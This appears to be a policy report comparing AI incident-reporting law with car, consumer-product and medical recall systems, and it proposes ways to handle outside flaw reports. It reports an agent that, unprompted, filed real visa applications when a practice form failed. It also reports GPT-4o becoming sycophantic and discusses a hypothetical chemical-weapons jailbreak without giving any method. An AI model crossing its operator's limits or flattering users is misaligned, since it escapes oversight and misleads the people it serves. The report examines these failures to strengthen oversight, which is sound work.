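The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to Fischer and Presta, the definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property.

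Europe's definition is broader than California's in that it covers injuries even when the developer has not lost control of its model. If one of the most powerful models caused a child to be given a double dose and end up in hospital, its developer might well have to report the error in Europe but not in California. However, "undue delay" is vaguer than 15 days or 72 hours, so it is harder to tell when a developer is late.

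The European definition probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, whereas California's officials had concluded that the attack was below their threshold. A regulator that asks questions in doubtful cases gives developers a reason to report them. However, GovAI notes that the EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with other companies.

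The AI Act's duty to report incidents is owed to the AI Office and doesn't by itself entitle the person who first reported the problem to an answer. The Cyber Resilience Act is more promising for outsiders because, as Cattell and colleagues note, it requires software manufacturers to run a vulnerability disclosure process. How much it helps people who report problems to AI developers depends on whether a model that runs on the developer's own servers counts as a product under the act, and whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. A database that anyone can open clearly involves a security vulnerability, but a jailbreak is much more doubtful, since most of the company policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them from security programs.

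### Requests from Washington

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report cases in which their agents break out. The White House has instead made demands and published advice.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department when it was supposed to be using a practice form. The practice form had failed to load, so the model found the real one on a department website. The department processed none of the applications. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

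Soon afterwards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices. They define a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Developers can share information about both with the three agencies.

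The visa applications and the Hugging Face attack would probably both count as control incidents. But the guidance excludes cases where someone hostile directed the model's actions. Hoefer considers this distinction sensible because a person tricking a model is a very different problem from a model crossing a boundary unprompted. The exclusion means that the broadest official definition in the US still leaves out most jailbreaks. The Super Intelligence Force is considering jailbreaks too, so its eventual process may cover them.

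Voluntary federal guidance could also become binding through California's law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services approve federal rules or guidance with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standards instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. This would help outside reporters only if the federal standards covered their reports.

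### One jailbreak under each law

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that, nine times out of ten, gets a leading model to give detailed help with a chemical weapon. She emails the evidence to the developer and tells nobody else. Nobody has used the jailbreak to hurt anyone. After a month, she has received only an automatic acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI was similar.

California law doesn't require the developer to report anything. Nobody has accessed the weights, no catastrophe has happened, and the developer hasn't lost control of the model in a way that caused an injury. The only deception was by the researcher, who deceived the model. Neither the 15-day deadline nor the 24-hour rule applies, because both require a critical safety incident. The researcher can use the state's portal, but she would have trouble explaining truthfully why her finding qualifies, and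 the office could decide not to review it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a chemical weapons jailbreak is clearly relevant to those risks. A company could use its framework to promise to answer reports of such jailbreaks within a week. But the law largely lets companies design their own practices, so a developer that made no such promise wouldn't break the reporting rule by ignoring the person who reported the jailbreak.

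New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines, but they define an incident essentially as California does, so the researcher's email doesn't start the 72 hours there either. It also doesn't meet New York's "reasonable belief" test, because she has only told the developer how an incident could occur, which gives it no reason to believe that one has.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer probably doesn't have to report the jailbreak, since it has caused none of the listed harms. The researcher could cite the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches, but getting a forbidden answer in her own chat is not much like breaking into someone's computer. Her best legal argument for getting an answer would be that the Cyber Resilience Act covers both the hosted model and this kind of flaw, because the developer would then need a process for receiving her report.

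The federal practices exclude the jailbreak because the researcher directed the model's behavior. The federal government might still act if it heard about her finding. It restricted Fable 5 over the jailbreak that Amazon found, even though no one was known to have been harmed. But Amazon had access to senior officials that few researchers have.

If a criminal found the same jailbreak and used it in an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would have to notify California within 15 days of discovering the incident, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it still posed an imminent danger. New York and Illinois would allow 72 hours, and the AI Office would expect a report without undue delay. The researcher's email could become important evidence of what the developer knew. But the developer would still owe these duties to governments, and she might never get a reply.

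For the most part, then, these laws require developers to tell governments about harm but not to answer outsiders who report flaws before harm occurs. The state laws require even less, because they leave out most of the harm that AI does to individuals. The Cyber Resilience Act may be an exception for security flaws. CISA requires US civilian agencies to have disclosure policies, but that rule doesn't extend to AI developers.

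The table compares the incident-reporting rules, including the two federal ones that are not laws.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | How an outsider's report could matter | Must the developer report the unused jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if the incident poses imminent danger | The outsider can use a public portal, but the state need not review the report | No |
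| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers to a state office | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, for imminent danger | It could start the 72 hours if an incident has occurred | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | It could alert the developer to a reportable incident | No |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | It could alert the developer to a serious incident | Probably not |
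| White House demand | AI developers to federal officials | Immediately | It could alert the developer to an incident | Unclear until the process is ready |
| US agencies' practices | AI developers to NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA | Voluntary | It could alert the developer to a control incident or near miss | No |

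## How do recall systems take an outside complaint to closure?

If a car's engine cuts out on the highway, the owner can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead of relying on the carmaker to act. NHTSA is a US agency that can investigate the defect, order a recall and track how many cars the manufacturer repairs. Other agencies handle complaints about consumer products and medical devices. All three systems are decades old and many of their records are public, so their failures are much better documented than those of AI developers.

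### From a complaint to a recall

A vehicle owner starts by answering a questionnaire online or by phone. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that owners can describe the problem in their own words and don't have to give their names, although investigators can do more with a complaint if they can contact the sender. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Vehicle Complaint Process*, technical experts review every complaint and the agency posts all of them on its website.

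Screeners first remove complaints that aren't about vehicle safety, such as those about seat upholstery or potholes. Investigators then look for similar cases in crash databases, insurance records and news reports. They also have figures on customer complaints, warranty claims, deaths and injuries, which manufacturers must regularly send to NHTSA. A complaint that the owner sent only to the carmaker can therefore show up in the agency's statistics.

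Staff use a grid of severity and frequency to decide which problems to investigate. In the generic version, a defect that could kill without warning is yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at the other four. A defect that causes only minor injuries is green except at the highest level, where it is yellow. There is no minimum number of complaints for opening an investigation. On November 13, 2026, NHTSA opened one after five reports that magnetic chest clips on a child car seat had broken into small pieces. At least one child had put a piece in their mouth.

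NHTSA normally begins an investigation with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which it formally asks the manufacturer for technical information and records of similar incidents. If that doesn't settle the question, investigators move to an *engineering analysis*, which can include laboratory tests and questions to rival manufacturers. If they find a safety defect and the manufacturer still hasn't acted, NHTSA can ask for a recall, then order one, and the Justice Department can go to court to enforce the order.

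Manufacturers start most recalls without NHTSA's influence. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) classifies only 123 of the 997 recalls in 2025 as influenced by the agency. But those 123 covered 15.8 million vehicles and items of equipment, about half of the year's total, so they were much larger on average than the other recalls.

Several steps have deadlines that the agency and the manufacturer can't set for themselves.

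| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a public petition for an investigation | NHTSA | 120 days after filing |
| Publish the reasons for denying a petition | NHTSA | 45 days after the decision |
| Report a safety defect | Manufacturer | 5 working days after it knew or should have known |
| Write to owners | Manufacturer | 60 days after the defect report |
| Report how many products it has repaired | Manufacturer | Every quarter for 8 quarters, then yearly for 3 years |

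The words "should have known" make it harder for a manufacturer to delay its defect report by ignoring complaints. If the repair isn't ready after 60 days, the manufacturer still has to warn owners, then write to them again when parts are available.

### What the person who complained gets back

NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations between April 2025 and March 2026, or about one investigation for every 2,000 complaints. This ratio is not a rejection rate, because many complaints describe the same defect, others turn out not to involve safety, and manufacturers start most recalls without an investigation.

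Still, most people who complain probably never get a substantive reply. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* tells them that experts may contact them for more information, but that "Not every complainant is contacted." The owner can search for her complaint on the website and see whether the agency has opened an investigation into her model. If it hasn't, she won't know whether an investigator is collecting similar cases or has dismissed hers.

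A complainant can get a decision by filing a formal petition. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, any interested person may ask for a defect order by setting out the supporting facts. The agency must approve or deny the petition within 120 days, and must publish its reasons for any denial in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

NHTSA can deny a petition without concluding that the car is safe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* lets the agency consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court. But a petitioner, unlike someone who only fills in the questionnaire, has a right to a dated decision with public reasons, which she can take to a journalist or a member of Congress.

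### The General Motors ignition switch

From the 2003 model year, General Motors (GM) fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of "run" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

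Drivers of GM cars began complaining to NHTSA in 2003, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014. The New York Times then searched the agency's public records and found more than 260 complaints that affected cars had suddenly shut off.

GM knew about the stalling too. Its engineers considered several repairs in 2005, but the company treated the problem as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety. It sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings. In 2006, a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. This silent fix protected buyers of newer cars but left everyone else with the old switch. The unchanged number also misled investigators who later tried to work out why newer cars had fewer problems.

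In 2007, a NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in two of the affected models, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A Wisconsin state trooper had already linked the key's position to the airbags' failure in a crash report. An agency panel decided that the data didn't show a clear trend and declined to investigate. The agency looked at the airbags again in 2010 and made the same decision.

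Someone outside GM eventually found the explanation. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, her family's lawyer hired an engineer, who compared the switch from her car with a newer one and saw that GM had changed the design. GM began its recall in February 2014 and expanded it to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM also paid a $35 million penalty for failing to report the defect within five working days.

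An independent agency had received and published these complaints for 11 years, but that wasn't enough to get the switch replaced. The stalling and airbag complaints seemed unrelated until somebody understood how the switch connected them. When the agency declined to investigate in 2007, it didn't have to publish its reasons, so nobody outside could point out the connection it had missed.

Government auditors had warned about such decisions before the recall. Automotive Fleet reported their finding that NHTSA had no systematic process for tracking complaints or recording decisions made before an investigation. According to its article *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015), an audit after the recall also found problems with the agency's data analysis, staff numbers, training and use of its powers over carmakers. The National Law Review reports that a single person initially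 screened each complaint, relying on experience, judgment and informal guidance.

### Investigations that run late

NHTSA began to reorganize its defects office in 2016. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department independently, then sampled investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Its report, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that 26 of the 27 sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed their targets, as did seven of the eight from 2021.

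| Type of investigation | Target at the time | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample | Target now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public petition | 120 days | 339 days | 175 days | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) | 18 months |
| Check on how a recall is going | 120 days | 488 days | None in sample | 8 months |

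Even these averages are too low, because eleven of the older investigations and four of the newer ones were still open when the auditors did their analysis. The improvement in 2021 is also less certain, because the newer cases had less time to become very late.

Some petitioners waited far beyond the legal limit. One learned after 331 days that NHTSA had granted the petition, and another waited 695 days for a denial. Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and time spent waiting for manufacturers. They also said managers had needed longer to word the denials tactfully.

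A lack of staff doesn't fully explain the delays. The office grew from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021, yet it opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses each year as before. NHTSA responds that it now talks to manufacturers regularly and persuades them to recall cars earlier, without a formal investigation. That may well be faster when it works, but the auditors describe a case in which the agency didn't open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and couldn't remember discussing the problem.

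The auditors also looked at problems that hadn't reached a formal investigation. Of 182 under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The auditors picked ten of the highest-scoring problems and found five still under review more than eight months later. Three of the five were red on the agency's risk grid.

More than half of the 13 preliminary evaluations the auditors checked also lacked at least one document that should have been on the public website. An owner who looked there could have misjudged how far an investigation had progressed.

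NHTSA has since doubled its target for preliminary evaluations to about eight months and extended its target for engineering analyses from 12 months to 18. The auditors had recommended that it check whether its targets were realistic, so this was a legitimate response. The longer targets will also make more investigations count as on time, even if none gets faster. The agency can't extend the 120-day deadline for petitions, because Congress set it.

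### How many vehicles manufacturers repair

A recall can begin on time and still leave most of the dangerous cars on the road. NHTSA therefore measures the recall completion rate:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unreachable) × 100

A recalled vehicle counts as remedied if a mechanic repairs it or inspects it and finds that it needs no repair. Volkswagen recalled 6,499 vehicles because their high-voltage batteries could short-circuit, and it began notifying owners on July 24, 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V726* (2026) lists 2,478 of these vehicles as remedied in the first report, 3,722 in the second and 4,380 in the third. By spring 2026, the completion rate was 67%, and anyone could see that 2,119 vehicles had not yet been remedied.

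This is about average. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a completion rate of 65.8%, weighted by number of vehicles, for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The annual report puts the average for 2024 at 73.4%, the highest in 11 years, but this figure may be too high. NHTSA normally includes a recall only after five quarterly reports, unless it reaches 100% completion sooner. For a recent year, the average therefore includes the fastest recalls but omits slower ones that started at the same time.

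Age makes a large difference to completion rates. The table shows the rates for recalls from 2018 to 2022, taken from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025).

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 84% |
| 4 to 9 years | 63% |
| 10 years or more | 34% |

The original table reverses the last two figures. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the report's detailed figures show lower rates for older vehicles. Owners take new cars back to dealers for warranty work, but manufacturers lose track of older cars as they change hands.

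Slow remedies also reduce the completion rate. A manufacturer that has a remedy within 60 days can expect to repair about 80% of the vehicles, compared with roughly half if the remedy takes more than a year. Part of this difference may be due to the kind of recall rather than the delay. Between 2021 and 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a remedy within 60 days, but they covered only 53% of the vehicles, since large recalls tend to take longer.

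The rates are much lower for tires, child seats and other equipment, with yearly averages ranging from 5% to 57% between 2021 and 2024. NHTSA's main explanation is that states register vehicles, so manufacturers can find most vehicle owners, but they may not know who bought a child seat.

Many car owners don't receive the recall letter. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been getting its notices. Other owners suspect that the letter is a scam, or don't understand the danger. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason they hadn't acted. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as those from manufacturers' letters alone, probably because owners trusted the sender. Australia refused to register vehicles that still had defective Takata airbags, which can spray metal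 fragments into the car, and its recall reached 99.9% completion. US law doesn't require owners to get a recalled car repaired, and dealers can generally sell used cars with unrepaired defects.

The completion rate is still a claim by the manufacturer. NHTSA can't verify how many vehicles the company repaired or how many it was right to exclude. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 500 and labels 200 unreachable. Its completion rate is 62.5%, but if all 200 are still on the road, the true rate is 50%. According to NHTSA, one organization found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit had the wrong label.

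NHTSA can open an investigation if owners report that the remedy doesn't work or that they can't get it. This is similar to reopening a report that a developer has closed as fixed. NHTSA's *2025 annual recall completion rates* warns against comparing manufacturers by their rates, because the age of their cars and the supply of parts differ. A low rate is a good reason to ask a company questions, but it doesn't prove it was careless.

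### Consumer products and the 24-hour rule

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers thousands of kinds of household product. Consumers, health professionals, child care providers and public officials can report harm, or a risk of harm, on its website SaferProducts.gov. A report must identify the product and its manufacturer, describe the harm or risk, and include the sender's contact details. The commission doesn't publish the sender's name and gives it to the manufacturer only if the sender agrees.

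The commission must send an eligible report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable. It publishes the report on the tenth business day after sending it, so the public can usually read it within about three weeks. The manufacturer can add a comment, which appears beside the report. If the manufacturer claims that the report is materially inaccurate, the commission can delay publication by up to five more days while it checks.

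Unlike NHTSA's petition process, this doesn't give the sender a decision. But a manufacturer can't keep a complaint private by ignoring it, and has a reason to respond before customers see the complaint unanswered.

Publication can be unfair to a company whose product didn't cause the harm. In 2011, a manufacturer sued under a pseudonym to stop the commission from publishing a report about its product, and a federal judge agreed that the report was misleading. A company's right to comment and the check for inaccuracy reduce this risk, but parents who read a report may still remember only the accusation.

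Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must also report dangerous products to the commission themselves, within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product either has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, a company can investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days.

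The rules also presume that a company knows what a reasonable company taking proper care would know. They allow five days for information to reach the chief executive from an employee who should understand its importance. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline indefinitely by leaving a complaint with customer service. New York's AI law is less clear on this point.

In December 2018, the exercise company Peloton began receiving reports that people, pets and objects were being pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. It didn't report the problem to the commission until March 2021, and by then it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. It later agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for failing to report immediately. Although Peloton missed the 24-hour limit, the limit gave the commission a clear standard for penalizing the delay.

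Recalls of consumer products often fail to correct the products that people already own. At a workshop in 2017, the commission presented figures showing that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The overall rate is higher because companies can easily remove unsold goods from warehouses and shops.

Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 600 are in shops and 400 in people's homes. If it removes all 600 from sale and 24 of the 400 customers respond, its correction rate is 62% overall but only 6% among customers. Up to 376 homes could still have a dangerous heater. Some of those heaters may be in landfill, because people throw away cheap heaters without telling anyone. The 6% rate may therefore understate how many customers are safe, but it is still a good measure of how few respond.

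### Medical products and the end of a recall

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for deciding when a recall is over. Patients and health workers can report problems with drugs and devices through its MedWatch program. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, or five working days in some urgent cases.

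The FDA publishes device reports in a searchable database. As with NHTSA, someone who sends a report gets an acknowledgement but may hear nothing more unless the agency has questions.

Companies start most medical recalls voluntarily. The FDA classifies each recall by how dangerous the product is, from Class I, where it could cause serious harm or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. The company writes to the hospitals, pharmacies and distributors that received the product, then checks whether they got the message and acted on it. FDA guidelines set out five levels for these *effectiveness checks*.

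| Level | Share of recipients the company checks | Checks if 2,000 hospitals received the product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2,000 |
| B | Between 10% and 100%, decided case by case | 201 to 1,999 |
| C | 10% | 200 |
| D | 2% | 40 |
| E | None | 0 |

More dangerous recalls generally get more checks, which is a practical way to verify the work without inspecting everything. The checks can reveal hospitals that never opened the recall letter, which a company would miss if it counted only the letters it sent. But a hospital that confirms it has acted may still have overlooked a device in a storeroom.

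During the recall, the company sends the FDA regular status reports on how many recipients it notified, how many responded, how many products it recovered or corrected, and what the effectiveness checks found. When the company thinks it has finished, it can ask the FDA to terminate the recall. The agency terminates it in writing once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts and that it is reasonable to assume the products are gone or corrected.

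A company therefore can't officially close its own recall, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself when a safety report is closed. The FDA's "reasonable efforts" standard still leaves a lot to judgment because it doesn't specify how many products may remain. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked specific criteria for deciding whether a device recall had been completed effectively. Termination means someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that every device has been found.

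### Cuts and changes since 2025

Staff cuts have affected these systems more than rule changes have. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), NHTSA had 790 employees at its 2024 peak and 554 in January 2026, a fall of 30%. Its 2026 funding was also $23 million below the reduced amount the administration had requested.

The cuts haven't visibly reduced the number of investigations. NHTSA opened 38 in the year to March 2026, compared with 37 in 2019, when it received a similar number of complaints. It influenced 123 recalls in 2025, up from 47 in 2024. But some of those recalls may have resulted from work staff did before the cuts, and none of these figures measures how long investigations now take.

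NHTSA's deadlines for petitions, owner letters and completion reports remain in place. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed requiring manufacturers to contact owners electronically as well as by first-class mail, and it still described this as a proposal in its April 2026 report to Congress. Email and messages on a car's screen could reach people who have moved, so the delay probably matters more to owners of older cars than to those who still visit a dealer.

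In May 2025, President Trump removed three of the CPSC's five commissioners, and in July the Supreme Court allowed the removals to take effect while the case continued. Another commissioner left in August, leaving one. A statute sets the deadlines for sending and publishing reports, and they don't require a vote by the commissioners, but staff still have to process the reports.

In March 2025, the government announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said the cuts would not affect inspectors or product reviewers. Later that year, the FDA extended its early alerts to all medical devices. These alerts warn the public about potentially serious problems before the agency finishes classifying the recall, so information may reach hospitals sooner.

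The inspector general offices that audit agencies have shrunk too. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, reports that the average office at a Cabinet department has lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024. Outsiders know how late NHTSA's investigations were because one of these offices read the files. With fewer auditors, a similar slowdown could now go unnoticed for longer.

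### What makes these systems auditable

Five features let outsiders check whether an agency or manufacturer acted on a complaint. Each recall system has some of them, but an ordinary complaint rarely benefits from all five.

| Feature | Vehicles | Consumer products | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent intake | NHTSA | CPSC | FDA |
| Public record | Complaints, investigations and repair counts | Reports with manufacturers' comments | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions |
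| Fixed clock for outside reports | 120 days, for petitions only | About three weeks to publication | None for answering an ordinary report |
| Written reasons for refusal | For petitions only | Not for ordinary reports | Not for ordinary reports |
| Closure tied to a count | Manufacturers' counts of repaired vehicles | Companies' counts of corrected products | Companies' counts, effectiveness checks and FDA termination |

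When an independent body collects complaints, it keeps a copy that the manufacturer can't lose or reclassify. If the copies are also public, journalists and lawyers can search them for patterns that officials missed, as The New York Times did with the GM complaints. But nobody has verified most of these reports, and a popular product may collect more of them than a dangerous one that few people own.

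A fixed deadline is most useful when someone other than the agency sets it and the start date is on record. The inspector general could show, without judging the petition's merits, that a 695-day wait for a decision exceeded the deadline. But the deadline didn't make the agency act on time, and petitioners got no automatic remedy when it was late.

Written reasons let people challenge the substance of a decision. A sentence saying that airbag failures in two GM models didn't stand out from those in similar cars would have shown engineers and crash investigators what to dispute. Writing reasons for all 76,000 complaints a year would take much of the time staff need for investigations. Giving reasons only for petitions keeps the work manageable, but favors people who know that petitions exist and can assemble the evidence.

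Counting fixed products keeps companies from treating an announcement as a repair. The choice of denominator still matters, as the CPSC's 65% and 6% show, and so does independent checking. NHTSA publishes detailed counts that it can't verify, while the FDA requires checks on some recalls but closes them under a looser standard. Combining NHTSA's public counts with the FDA's sample checks would give outsiders better evidence than either agency now provides.

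## Which recall practices could work for AI systems?

Recall procedures for handling complaints suit AI better than those for repairing or retrieving products. An agency could log a report about a chatbot, set a date for a decision and publish its reasons, much as it can for a car. But chatbots aren't repaired at a dealer, and a developer can't retrieve copies of a model that people have downloaded.

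### The two fields stage by stage

| Stage | Recall systems | AI systems | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A public agency takes complaints about every manufacturer | Each developer takes its own; CERT/CC and a few others take reports about any of them | Worse, because the company often has the only copy apart from the reporter's |
| Notice to the maker | The CPSC forwards reports; NHTSA can demand similar complaints | The reporter usually has to find every affected developer | Worse |
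| Deadline | Law sets some deadlines for agencies and manufacturers | Companies mostly set their own; state laws cover only extreme incidents | Worse |
| Investigation | The agency can demand records and test products | The developer investigates itself, but outsiders can often reproduce the flaw | Less authority, much cheaper testing |
| Remedy | Repair, replacement or refund, often over years | New model, filter or rollback, sometimes within a day | Better for hosted models, worse for downloaded ones |
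| Check on the remedy | Manufacturers' counts, plus sample checks for some medical recalls | Sometimes a retest by the reporter | Easier to do, but rarely required |
| Public record | Complaints, investigations and repair counts | Blog posts, incident databases and some CERT/CC notes | Worse |

AI systems are easier to test than cars. The engineer who explained the General Motors deaths needed the switch from a wrecked car, while a researcher with an ordinary account can ask a chatbot the same question 60 times in an afternoon. Most of what is missing for AI is administrative: a dated copy of the report kept outside the company, a deadline for a decision, and a written reason when the company refuses to act.

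### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, faster than any carmaker could recall a car. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early use and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

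By NHTSA's measure, the completion rate went from zero to 100% in a day, and no user had to do anything. But the rate would also have been 100% if the restored version had been just as sycophantic. More useful measures are how long people were exposed (about three days between the full release and the start of the rollback) and whether a retest still finds the problem. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI could contact these people more easily than a child-seat maker could contact its customers, because many of the model's users have accounts.

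OpenAI could go back to an earlier version. If every version of a model had doubled the child's dose, the developer would have had to create a fix first.

The episode also shows how a developer can misuse its own feedback. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its test scores and a small trial with users looked good. The update included a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A developer that collects safety complaints through such a button should keep those complaints separate from ratings of how much people liked an answer.

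Completion rates are still useful when businesses build on a model. Suppose a developer repairs the dosing error in its newest version, but 60 of its 200 business customers stay on the old one. The completion rate is 70%, and the pharmacy chain may be among the 60. The developer can then set a date to switch off the old version, which gives it much more control than a carmaker waiting for owners to book an appointment.

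### Where the analogy fails

A developer can't switch off a model whose weights it has released. People can keep running their copies and build new models from them. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn the platforms that host the old one, but it usually has no list of who has a copy, so any recall completion rate would be a guess.

AI also has no agreed definition of a defect, so each organization sets its own. Recall law uses phrases that are open to argument too, such as "substantial hazard", but an agency or a court can settle what they mean. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two groups, one of which is security vulnerabilities. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, threaten concrete harm soon, and have a specific, feasible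 fix. Universal jailbreaks are in this group. Transluce will generally publish a vulnerability within 60 days of telling the developer, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix it and both sides agree to wait longer.

Transluce has no fixed waiting period before it publishes findings about behavioral flaws, such as sycophancy, manipulation and poor handling of mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one, and whether publicity would help people choose a safer product.

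This division also addresses much of the worry that publishing a flaw helps attackers. A public warning about the pharmacy chatbot would protect parents without helping criminals, but publishing a working method for getting chemical weapons advice would help criminals and endanger the public. For flaws like the second, an outside body could publish the dates and the developer's name early, as Project Zero does, and withhold the method for as long as it remains dangerous, which may be permanently for downloaded models.

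Fixing an AI system can also make it worse in other ways, whereas General Motors could fit a stronger ignition switch without making the car worse at anything else. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it presumably lost, at least temporarily, the update's memory improvements and fresher data. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked ordinary programming requests more often. A rule that demanded a complete fix by a fixed date could therefore push developers into blocking whole topics. A safer rule would set a deadline for the decision and require a public explanation if the repair will take longer.

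### A standard report and a coordination center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programs that accept more than security flaws, and shared infrastructure for getting reports to everyone affected. These proposals mostly concern the early rows of the table.

The standard report would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates, and include tags that help the recipient decide what to handle first. Developers and auditors could compare reports more easily, and an auditor would have the same starting date and description for each company.

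The disclosure programs would protect researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke those rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the protection should also cover punitive account bans. People who complain to NHTSA hardly need this, since a carmaker can't take back a car because its owner complained. An AI developer can close a researcher's account, and the researcher then can't use it to check whether the flaw still exists.

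The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the developers, data suppliers, hosting platforms, app makers and government agencies that need it, and later release it to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle developers' requests to extend it. Stanford HAI describes the center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and for what developers have done about them. If it recorded the date of each step, outsiders could calculate most of the waiting times that only developers can calculate now.

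The center would work by coordinating and publishing, so a developer that didn't mind the publicity could still ignore it. It would be closer to CERT/CC than to NHTSA. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would give the idea some official backing. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that the bill would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database of them. That would be the nearest thing in AI to NHTSA's complaint database, though a database alone wouldn't oblige developers to respond to reports.

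### What FLARE-AI delivers

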